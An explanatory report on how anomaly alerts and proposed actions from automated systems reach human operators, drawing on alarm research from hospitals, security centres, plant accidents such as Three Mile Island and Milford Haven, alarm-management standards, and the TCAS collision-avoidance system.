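# How interfaces present autonomous-system anomalies and alternative actions to human operators

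## How a machine's anomaly alerts reach a person

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks with little moment-to-moment human control, such as autopilots, driverless taxis, plant protection systems and software agents. Nearly all of them have an operator, a person who supervises the system and may have to step in when the system or a separate monitor detects an anomaly. The operator may be a pilot, nurse, control-room engineer or security analyst. An anomaly is a state or event outside what the designers expect the system to meet or do. It can be a fault, an outside hazard or an unfamiliar situation.

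An alert is a message to the operator that an anomaly may be present, and an alarm is an alert that requires a timely response. The interaction layer is the software between the detectors and the operator. It filters, groups, ranks, words and routes alerts, and carries the operator's answer back. The business process is the organisation's rules about who receives an alert, how soon they must answer, what they may decide and how cases move up the hierarchy. A problem in either can prevent a proper response even if the other works well, such as when the screen hides the most important line or nobody on the night shift has the authority to act.

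### The path of one alert

Computer security offers an unusually well-documented example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations centre of a supercomputing institute at the University of Illinois, where nine staff monitor thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users.

Every alert begins with an anomaly detector, the sensor logic, model or rule that flags readings that may indicate a problem. In Illinois, a network monitor records traffic, and a rule engine compares the logs with patterns that staff have defined in advance. The interaction layer is idle until the detector fires, but the business process starts earlier, when someone decides which patterns are worth a rule and how many misses the organisation will tolerate.

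The next step, filtering and ranking, is the core of the interaction layer. It merges duplicate alerts, drops those it can and puts the rest in order. Since 2020 the Illinois centre has also run a router that automatically blocks some suspicious addresses, so some alerts never need a human. The rules for which alerts software may close alone belong to the business process.

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the trade-off in how heavily to filter alerts. A simulated operator watches four delivery drones with eight readings each. The program that controls the screen loses points whenever the operator's belief about a reading is out of date, weighted by the reading's importance (100 for whether a rotor is turning, 1 for the distance to the target). It also loses 500 points for each highlight it displays, so highlighting a stopped rotor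 for one time step is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five steps of the operator not knowing. After training, the program often highlighted the critical events, but it sometimes showed no highlight when one would probably have helped. The study did not include real operators.

Alerts reach people with very different amounts of context. The Illinois analysts use a dashboard that combines network alerts with server logs and outside intelligence. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a children's hospital where most clinical alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but nothing about the patient. The message's wording and channel belong to the interaction layer, while which nurse gets it and how many other patients that nurse has are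 part of the business process.

The operator now has to work out what is happening and choose a response, which can range from a single command to a day-long plan. The interaction layer provides the supporting evidence and the possible actions, while the business process provides the playbook and sets the deadline and the limits of the operator's authority. Diagnosis often takes more than one person. In the Illinois records, 65% of the true attacks needed more than one analyst.

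The interaction layer then carries the command back to the machine and should show whether it took effect. If no answer arrives, the system takes its default action, which may be to wait, to carry on or to act alone. Finally, the software logs the alert and the response, and the organisation decides who reviews them. In Illinois, the analysts detected 66% of true attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards was mostly manual and took 53 days on average.

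In one case, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database at 03:42 on 10 November 2021 and downloaded three files to it two minutes later. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The alerts in the incident timeline cover the scanning and guessing but not the break-in, and 1,069 of roughly 1,100 record the same kind of login attempt. An interaction layer that grouped alerts by server and type would reduce them to about half a dozen lines. The analysts cut the server off, opened a ticket, confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related machines. On 23 December they restored an image of the server for forensics and shut it down.

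### Hits, misses and the alert threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and perception, sorts a detector's results into four kinds. A hit is an alert for a real anomaly, a false alarm is an alert without one, a miss is an anomaly without an alert, and a correct rejection is no alert when all is normal. Most detectors compute a score and alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better detector. The operator is also a detector, with a personal threshold for believing an alert. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

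Where should the threshold be? Let p be the probability, given everything the detector has measured, that an anomaly is present. Let C_FA be the cost of one false alarm: the operator's time, the interrupted work, any needless action such as stopping a train. Let C_miss be the extra harm when an anomaly passes without an alert, compared with the same anomaly caught in time. Sending an alert then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

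p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule with an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. For safety alerts, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, so the threshold is low. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100, and the detector should send even alerts that are almost 99% likely to be false.

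The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of all the cases to which the detector assigns a probability of 1% turn out to be real anomalies. Silva Filho and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods produce overconfident models, and that checking calibration takes a large and varied set of cases. Such a set is hard to collect for anomalies, which are rare by definition.

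When anomalies are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a detector checks a system in 10,000 intervals, one of which contains a real anomaly. It catches 99% of anomalies and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. On average, it will produce 0.99 true alerts and 99.99 false ones (1% of 9,999), so any given alert has a 0.98% chance of being true. To make half the alerts true at the same detection rate, engineers would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 normal intervals.

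Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because car collisions are so rare, most warnings from even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will be false. Stefan Axelsson first made this point about computer security, and two decades later *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists the problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

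Designers can also build the base rate directly into the alert threshold. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021), a paper on voice recognition, gives the Bayes threshold for the strength of the evidence. The system should alert when the evidence is more than C_FA(1 − π) / (C_miss π) times as likely under an anomaly as under normal conditions, where π is the base rate and C_FA and C_miss measure how bad a false alarm and a miss are. If one interval in 10,000 contains an anomaly and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 101. An alert from the example detector is 99 times as likely under an anomaly (99% against 1%), which is just below the threshold, so leaving the detector off would do slightly less harm on average.

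Few organisations can state exactly how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm, but they can work out how large the difference must be to justify a change in threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured AI models that check the work of other AI systems, with and without a detailed record of the steps behind the work. The record cut the miss rate from 1.4% to 0% and raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

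Another approach is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many anomalies as possible within it. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that listens for road hazards hidden from view. A limit of 1% of time windows produced 58 false alarms per hour of driving, and a limit of 5% produced 262. These hourly figures are rough because the test recordings held only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so 58 per hour represents about six actual alarms. They still show that a low percentage can mean frequent alarms, so designers should state the limit in alarms per hour, as a driver will experience it.

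### Why operators ignore alerts or answer late

The threshold rule is right only if the operator acts on every alert. If the operator acts on only a share r of the true ones, an alert prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes C_FA / (C_FA + r × C_miss). When a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a fall in r from 1 to 0.1 raises the right threshold from 1% to about 9%. The value of r depends in turn on how many false alarms the operator has already received.

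*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach, used in almost all safety-related workplaces, in which designers set alert thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. The resulting false alarms can reduce trust, slow reactions and make people less inclined to respond at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm outperforms a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

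An operator who ignores an alert isn't necessarily careless. After answering a hundred alerts and finding only one real anomaly, an operator has good reason to expect the next alert to be false, and usually has other work to do.

The clearest field evidence here comes from the hospital study by Bonafide and colleagues, who filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and classified 5,070 alarms. In the intensive care unit, 87.1% of clinical alarms required no action, as did 99.0% on the general ward. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next potentially critical one. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill patients were, so a busy shift could explain part of the delay. A larger follow-up, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio,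 Holmes and colleagues, 2017), found that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable and that the mean response time was over ten minutes.

The nurses were probably responding selectively rather than ignoring the alarms. In a research summary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the average response time was seven minutes, but it was under one minute for alarms that required action. Nurses seem to have other ways of telling which alarms matter, such as knowing the patient, which is reassuring, but the alarms themselves seem to be a poor guide.

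The hospital data also show that "false alarm" can mean either a misreading of the patient's state or a correct reading that required no action. In intensive care, 75.6% of clinical alarms were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. Better sensors would not fix that gap. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in Illinois, where analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day over four years. About 49% were benign triggers (the rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate explanation), and at least 27% were failed attacks. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks. Despite their volume, the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

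These figures come from one research institute with an unusually open network. For businesses more widely, *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, which found that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, that they cannot deal with 67% of them, and that 83% are false positives. Vectra sells products that promise to reduce alerts, so its numbers warrant some caution, but they are consistent with the other figures.

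Laboratory results are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people made little use of unreliable warnings, but it also lists simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that false alarms have often hurt performance and trust more than misses have, but mostly in tasks where people could not easily see whether the system was right. When the mistakes are obvious, false alarms and misses may do similar damage. On a railway, a false alarm may delay a train by a few minutes, while a miss may kill someone. The cry-wolf effect is real, but its size depends on the task, so a false-alarm rate that works in one setting may not work in another.

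### What the interface offers

Once the alert has the operator's attention, the interface can leave the response entirely to the operator, prepare almost all of it, or do something in between. Most designs take one of seven forms.

| Form | What reaches the operator | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Status only | A warning or reading, with no action attached | The system usually carries on |
| One recommendation | A single course of action, marked as the one to take | Usually nothing changes |
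| Ranked options | Several courses of action, best first by the machine's criteria | Usually nothing changes |
| Unranked options | Several courses of action, with no preference marked | Usually nothing changes |
| Question with fixed answers | A request for a judgement, such as yes or no | The system usually waits, or takes a cautious default |
| Approval before action | A prepared action that needs consent | The action does not happen |
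| Veto within a time limit | An action that will start when a countdown ends | The action happens |

Designs often combine these approaches, for instance in a ranked list whose top entry still needs approval. Approval and veto can look nearly identical on screen, with the same proposed action and the same two buttons. But if the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy or asleep, the system goes ahead with the action under veto and not under approval.

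*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for comparing such designs. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A status-only alert automates the first two and leaves the rest to the operator. Option sets and recommendations also automate part of decision selection, and shorter lists automate more of it. Approval and veto extend automation to implementation. With a fixed-answer question, the machine may still select the decision and carry it out, while the human does part of the analysis.

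*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar list for nuclear plants. It separates "operation by consent", where automation acts when operators direct it to, from "operation by exception", where it runs alone except that operators approve critical decisions in specified circumstances. Its general principle is that people should be in charge of the automation and able to stop it. It allows exceptions, such as automatic reactor shutdown, where people cannot act reliably in the time available.

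Researchers disagree about whether these schemes predict anything. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic plant settings, agree with an earlier critic, David Kaber, that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are more useful for describing what a machine does than for predicting how well its operator will perform.

### Measuring whether it works

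Researchers in this field commonly measure five things about operators. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right, ideally with misses and false alarms counted separately. Tests of accuracy should include trials in which the machine is wrong, because only those can reveal automation bias, which is following a machine's advice, or its silence, when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Response time runs from the alert to a defined reaction (in the hospital study, the nurse entering the room or looking in through a window or door). Mental workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers demands, effort and frustration. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Experimenters commonly test it by pausing a simulation and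 asking the operator about the situation. Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the system. More trust is not always better, and O'Hara and colleagues ask for well-calibrated trust, which involves knowing when the automation can be relied on and when it needs watching.

Whether operators like an interface is a sixth thing to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the other five. Operators can accurately report that a screen feels clear, but they can't easily report what they would have decided with a different screen, and they may never learn about an anomaly they missed. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles about tasks and expected automation. They deliberately didn't ask about display preferences because their earlier research had shown that experts' intuitions about displays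 are unreliable. The alarm experiment described in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* collected operators' opinions alongside measures of plant performance, task performance, situation awareness and workload.

Features that sound helpful can make decisions worse. One example is transparency, which is how far an interface shows the machine's goals, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people raised more false alarms with a more transparent detection aid when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, but found no such effect at 83%. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

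Interfaces in a cockpit, a control room and a driverless-taxi depot look nothing alike, but six questions make them comparable:

- What triggers the message, and how often is the trigger wrong?
- What does the operator see, including evidence for and against the alert?
- What may the operator choose, and can they do something that is not on the list?
- What happens if nobody answers?
- Who has the last word when the operator and the machine disagree?
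- What does the system record, and does anyone review it?

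## Alarm floods in plant control rooms

Nuclear plants, refineries and chemical works rely mostly on status-only alerts, such as a horn, a flashing lamp or a new line on a list when a reading crosses a limit. Automatic protection systems handle the dangers that develop fastest, so if no operator responds, the default action is often a shutdown.

A single alarm of this kind is easy to handle, but the parts of a plant are so closely connected that one fault can push dozens of readings past their limits within minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 showed how dangerous this can be. The industry now has a detailed process for preventing alarm floods, but there is much less evidence about how much it helps operators.

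### Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Eight seconds later the reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve had opened to release pressure and should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

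The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room when the alarms began, testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed.

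Some of the signals in that flood pointed to the real problem. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm reported high water in the sump of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. The crew knew that the pipe was hot, but it usually ran at almost 200°F because of a small leak, and they expected it to cool slowly after the valve had opened.

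Long before the accident, staff at the plant had learned that a lit alarm might mean very little. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous but never resolved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

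The alarm flood explains only part of what went wrong. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators overrode it, cutting the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because a gauge suggested that the system was overfilling. According to the commission, leaving the cooling alone would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

The operators were also misled by a light that showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. They took it to mean that the valve had closed. Better sorting of alarms would not have fixed that light. The President's Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. The flood of alarms probably did its harm by hiding evidence that could have changed the operators' minds.

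### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff spent about five hours trying to steady the plant. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. It overfilled the knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid before it reaches the flame. A pipe at the drum's outlet then broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people and caused around £48 million in damage.

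Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its investigation in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and spent only five seconds on each, acknowledging them would have taken slightly more than 11 minutes, leaving no time for diagnosis. The alarms they missed included the one for a high level in the knock-out drum.

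The regulator concluded that the system had too many alarms and ranked them poorly. It also found that the displays gave no useful overview of the process and that training had not prepared staff for a long upset. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven Incident Summary 24 Jul 94* recommends documenting the operator's response to alarms and limiting their number to what one person can monitor. It also recommends a critical high-level alarm on knock-out drums, so that liquid removal starts promptly and runs fast enough to prevent an overflow.

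In both accidents, the control room had wrong information about one valve but plenty of correct information about the effects. To catch the error, the operators would have had to find the few alarms that contradicted what they believed, and the flood of alarms made that very hard.

### The rules for alarms

Three documents now guide most alarm management in the process industries. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, first published in 1999 and updated in a fourth edition in 2024. ISA-18.2 (2016) is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022) is an international standard that was developed from ISA-18.2. They differ in detail but describe much the same process.

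It starts with a written alarm philosophy, in which the company says what counts as an alarm, how it will set priorities and who may change them. A team that includes operators and process engineers then reviews the alarms one at a time, a step known as rationalisation. For each alarm, the team has to write down:

- what could cause it
- what will happen if nobody responds
- what the operator should do
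- how much time the operator has

If the team cannot name an action other than acknowledging the message, the message is not an alarm, and the team removes it from the alarm list. The reading can stay on a display or in an event log, where people can look it up without a horn sounding.

The rule also removes accurate messages that need no response, such as a notice that a pump has started. These are the plant's equivalent of valid but non-actionable hospital alarms. Old panels needed a new lamp and wiring for each message, but adding one in modern control software takes almost no work, so alarm lists tend to grow without a review.

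The team gives each remaining alarm a priority, based on how bad the consequence would be and how little time the operator has to prevent it. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The exact shares matter less than keeping the high-priority group small, because if most alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps an operator choose between them.

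Alarms can still arrive at the wrong time, and the standards allow several ways to silence them. Suppression by design uses logic that engineers prepare in advance. For example, when a compressor stops, the software can hide its low-flow and low-pressure alarms because they add no new information. Shelving lets an operator silence an alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. Staff can also take an alarm out of service during maintenance, with authorisation and a record. All three methods can hide a real anomaly, so each needs rules about who may use it and how the next shift will be told.

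The standards also give targets for the finished system. ISA-18.2 treats about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about 12 as the most one person can manage over a long period. More than 10 in 10 minutes counts as a flood, and a plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in one. Fewer than five alarms should be stale (active for more than 24 hours) on any day. Many of the 52 or more alarms lit at Three Mile Island would probably have counted as stale. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the flood threshold.

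A plant can meet these targets and still have alarm floods. A burst of 275 alarms once a month adds only about nine a day to the average, so the daily rate could still look excellent. Even the 1% limit allows about 100 minutes of flooding a week, which may well include the worst emergency of the year. Auditors therefore need to check the peak rate and what operators did during each flood. The limits are based largely on industry experience and estimates of how long an alarm takes to handle. They are sensible guides, but operators' ability to cope does not change sharply at the eleventh alarm.

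### One alarm through the review

This example uses invented numbers to show the method. Liquid must never fill more than 80% of a knock-out drum like the one at Milford Haven, and in a serious upset the level rises by two percentage points a minute. The existing high-level alarm sounds at 70%.

The team first works out how long a successful response takes. The operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, five to confirm it and three to start a large pump, and the pump needs five more minutes to stop the rise. That makes 15 minutes. The highest safe alarm setting is

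maximum level − rate of rise × total response time = 80 − 2 × 15 = 50%

At 70%, the operator has only five minutes. The old alarm has a real cause, a serious consequence and a sensible action, but it comes too late to be useful. The team's record for the new alarm might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Liquid enters the drum faster than the normal pump removes it |
| Consequence | Liquid reaches the flare line, which may break and release fuel |
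| Operator action | Start the large pump, then find the source and cut its flow |
| Time to respond | 15 minutes, including five for the pump to take effect |
| Setting | 50% |
| Priority | High |
| Suppression by design | None |
| Shelving | Only with the shift supervisor's consent, for a fixed time |

The team also moves a related "large pump running" alarm to the event log because it needs no response. A second alarm on the drum's level, at 75%, repeats the same instruction with two and a half minutes left, which is too late for a person to do much. The team might replace it with an automatic shutdown of whatever is feeding the drum.

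If routine draining often fills the drum to 55%, the lower setting would make the alarm sound regularly when nothing was wrong, and operators would learn to discount it. A common remedy for brief rises is to delay the alarm so that it sounds only if the level stays high. But a three-minute delay would leave operators three minutes less to respond, so the setting would have to fall another six points, to 44%, and more routine draining would reach it. It may be better to start the large pump automatically at 50% and sound an alarm only if the pump fails to start or the level keeps rising.

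The calculation allows two minutes for the operator to notice the alarm, which is reasonable on a quiet day but may be too short during a flood. If a flood stretches that to 12 minutes, the total becomes 25 minutes and the highest safe setting falls to 30%. The team therefore can't review the drum's alarm properly without knowing which other alarms will be sounding at the time. Automatic protection is much easier to justify where a flood is likely and the consequence is severe.

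After the change, the plant records how often the alarm sounds and whether operators take the listed action in time. If an alarm sounds every day and no one acts on it, the plant sends it back to the team.

### The Torino experiment

A group at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy tested several kinds of control-room support on 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff members. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. Each had an hour of training and an hour to work through three scenarios.

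The first group had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms and the same paper procedures, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of prioritisation. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that recommended actions.

In the easiest scenario, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to control a nitrogen valve by hand. In the next, the valve itself failed, and the participant had to discover the failure and switch to a backup. In the hardest, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until repairs were complete.

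The group with unprioritised alarms took longer to react and respond than the others, opened more plant diagrams than they needed, and acknowledged more alarms. Some followed the wrong procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical, and found the right procedure only after the first had failed. This is direct evidence that ranking alarms changes what operators do, and colour-coded priorities are easy to add. But Amazu and colleagues do not say how large the differences were, and the participants were novices with an hour's training, who may need a ranking more than experienced operators do.

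Prioritizing alarms did not keep participants focused on the critical ones, though. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none of them did. Participants also had instructions to deal only with critical alarms throughout, but they often worked on others, mainly when no critical alarm was active. Telling people to ignore an active alarm seems to be less effective than suppressing it.

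Several participants did not notice the AI recommendations immediately, and some who followed them skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and used the AI only when they had too little time to work through the full text. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

The experiment also measured workload and situation awareness. After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index and rated their own awareness, and observers questioned them during the simulation. The 2024 paper reports no group scores for either measure, so its findings concern speed and errors. The awareness scores would also be hard to compare across groups because the timing and content of the questions varied. Observers usually asked the first question around the sixth minute, but as early as the second in the AI group, where some questions were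 about the AI's suggestion instead of the alarms. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

Amazu and colleagues draw many practical lessons from these observations. Double-clicking an alarm should open the right procedure. Procedures should use the same names as the display and specify exactly how long to wait after an action, because participants told to wait for an unspecified time were tempted to act at once. The screen should show whether an action has worked, since participants who were unsure often abandoned correct steps. Buttons with very different effects should look different and sit far apart. One participant trying to close a window hit the emergency shutdown button instead because both buttons were blue.

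Their advice on the AI is more debatable. They suggest that operators should use their own judgement first and see a recommendation only when they choose to. This could limit overreliance and avoid giving operators a second set of instructions they didn't ask for. But participants used the AI mainly when they were short of time, which is when they could least spare the time to ask for help, and several overlooked suggestions that were already on the screen. The experiment did not compare recommendations on request with recommendations that appear automatically, so it can't show which works better.

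### Fewer alarms and better responses

Most research on nuisance alarms measures how many alarms a method removes. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt et al., 2025) reviews several examples. A method based on fault trees, which trace how component failures combine, cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. An analysis of a three-day industrial alarm flood found that alarms on two main readings would have been enough. Other methods use delays, filters, or different limits for different operating states such as start-up.

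Some of these reductions are large, but they don't show that operators found faults sooner or made fewer mistakes. An 80% cut in a flood of 275 alarms would still leave 55 in 11 minutes, five times the flood threshold. The effect on operators also depends on which alarms remain. If the software removes the one that contradicts a faulty valve indicator, the operator may be worse off with a shorter list. A convincing test would replay the same emergencies with and without the filter and measure how quickly and correctly operators respond.

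Herdt and colleagues note that letting operators change alarm limits has sometimes led to more missed events, and that adjusting the limits is extra work. But operators can have good reasons for wanting more alarms. In a nuclear plant field study that Herdt and colleagues cite, operators tightened limits or created early alarms for readings they suspected might drift. An alarm that helps an operator who is busy elsewhere may therefore be a nuisance to one already watching the reading.

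Herdt and colleagues tried to use an eye tracker to distinguish expected alarms from unexpected ones. Their software treated an alarm as expected if the person had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and the reading also showed signs of trouble. It marked expected alarms with a silent yellow outline instead of the normal yellow highlight and chime. Depending on the version, the sign of trouble was a reading close to a limit, a reading that fluctuated a lot, or a reading whose recent curve pointed past the limit.

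The participants were 24 engineering students with little or no experience of industrial operations. In each 70-second trial, they watched a set of readings, clicked on any they expected to trigger an alarm, and kept the water level in a separate tank between 20% and 60%. Each student tried all three versions and an ordinary alarm.

The quieter alarms did not significantly improve control of the tank (p = 0.263), but the students rated the eye-tracking versions as more usable than the ordinary alarm, and that difference was statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. Herdt and colleagues also suspect that controlling the tank took so much attention that the alarms made little difference. Real operators spend less time on manual control, so they might benefit more.

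When the software judged an alarm to be expected, the odds that the student had correctly predicted it were almost four times as high as in other trials. But many students failed to predict alarms that the software had quietened, which raises a safety concern. The software automatically acknowledged alarms most often for fluctuating readings, although students did not predict these best, perhaps because people look longer at things that confuse them. Herdt and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds to suit each operator and having the software assume that an operator is uncertain after more than a set number of looks.

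Even a perfect measure of attention would not show whether operators understood a reading they had seen. The crew at Three Mile Island knew that the drain pipe was hot but explained the heat away. An alarm system that used eye tracking could have registered the crew as aware of the reading and softened an alarm they needed to take more seriously.

Alarm load also remains a complaint in recently built control rooms. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports what 25 operators at Chinese nuclear plants with modern reactor designs, with an average of 12.4 years' experience, said puts them under pressure. The researchers coded 29 passages about alarms, of which 13 concerned many alarms at once, 11 how often alarms sounded and five nuisance alarms. Alarms ranked fourth among seven sources of stress, behind complex tasks (52 passages), emergencies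 and shift work. These counts show what operators talked about, not how much each problem affected their work, but they do suggest that alarm floods still trouble operators more than nuisance alarms do.

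## Collision-avoidance commands in aircraft cockpits

The collision-avoidance system in an airliner gives the pilots a single command, such as "Climb, climb", with no alternatives and no explanation, whereas an alarm in a plant control room signals a problem and leaves the response to the operator. The current system is TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Regulators worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry it. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last defence when pilots and controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

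Collision-avoidance commands are rare. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found 1,256 first commands in radar data covering more than nine million flight hours over Europe, or about one every 7,000 hours. Pilots are therefore unlikely to develop the alarm fatigue that nurses get from patient monitors, but they may well be out of practice at responding.

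### How TCAS II produces a command

TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each one's distance, bearing and altitude. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest to each other, which engineers call tau. In its simplest form,

tau = distance / closing speed

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time until they meet, called tau. For two airliners that are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, tau is 30 seconds. Tau is misleading when aircraft converge slowly, because a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also reacts when the distance falls below a fixed limit, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles depending on altitude, according to slides from the US Federal Aviation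 Administration. A similar test covers the vertical gap, and TCAS issues a command only if both tests indicate danger. Even then, it issues none if it predicts that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

The first message is usually a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. This status-only alert helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command despite its name. The software compares a climb with a descent and picks the one that will achieve a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet. If both would, it favors the one that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude. The commands are always vertical. On the pilots' display, a red arc marks the vertical speeds to avoid and a green arc marks the ones to fly.

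When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an upward command and the other a downward one. The software reassesses the situation every second. It can strengthen a command ("Increase climb"), weaken it once the gap is large enough, or reverse it ("Descend, descend now") if the other aircraft does something unexpected.

The effect of a command depends on how quickly the pilots respond. In the standard model described in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), pilots react to a first command after five seconds, then change their vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For later commands, the figures are 2.5 seconds and 0.35 g. At the first-command figures, an aircraft in level flight needs about eight seconds to reach the usual climb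 rate of 1,500 feet a minute. With 25 seconds' warning, it would gain about 460 feet. If the pilots took ten seconds to react instead of five, it would gain only about 335 feet.

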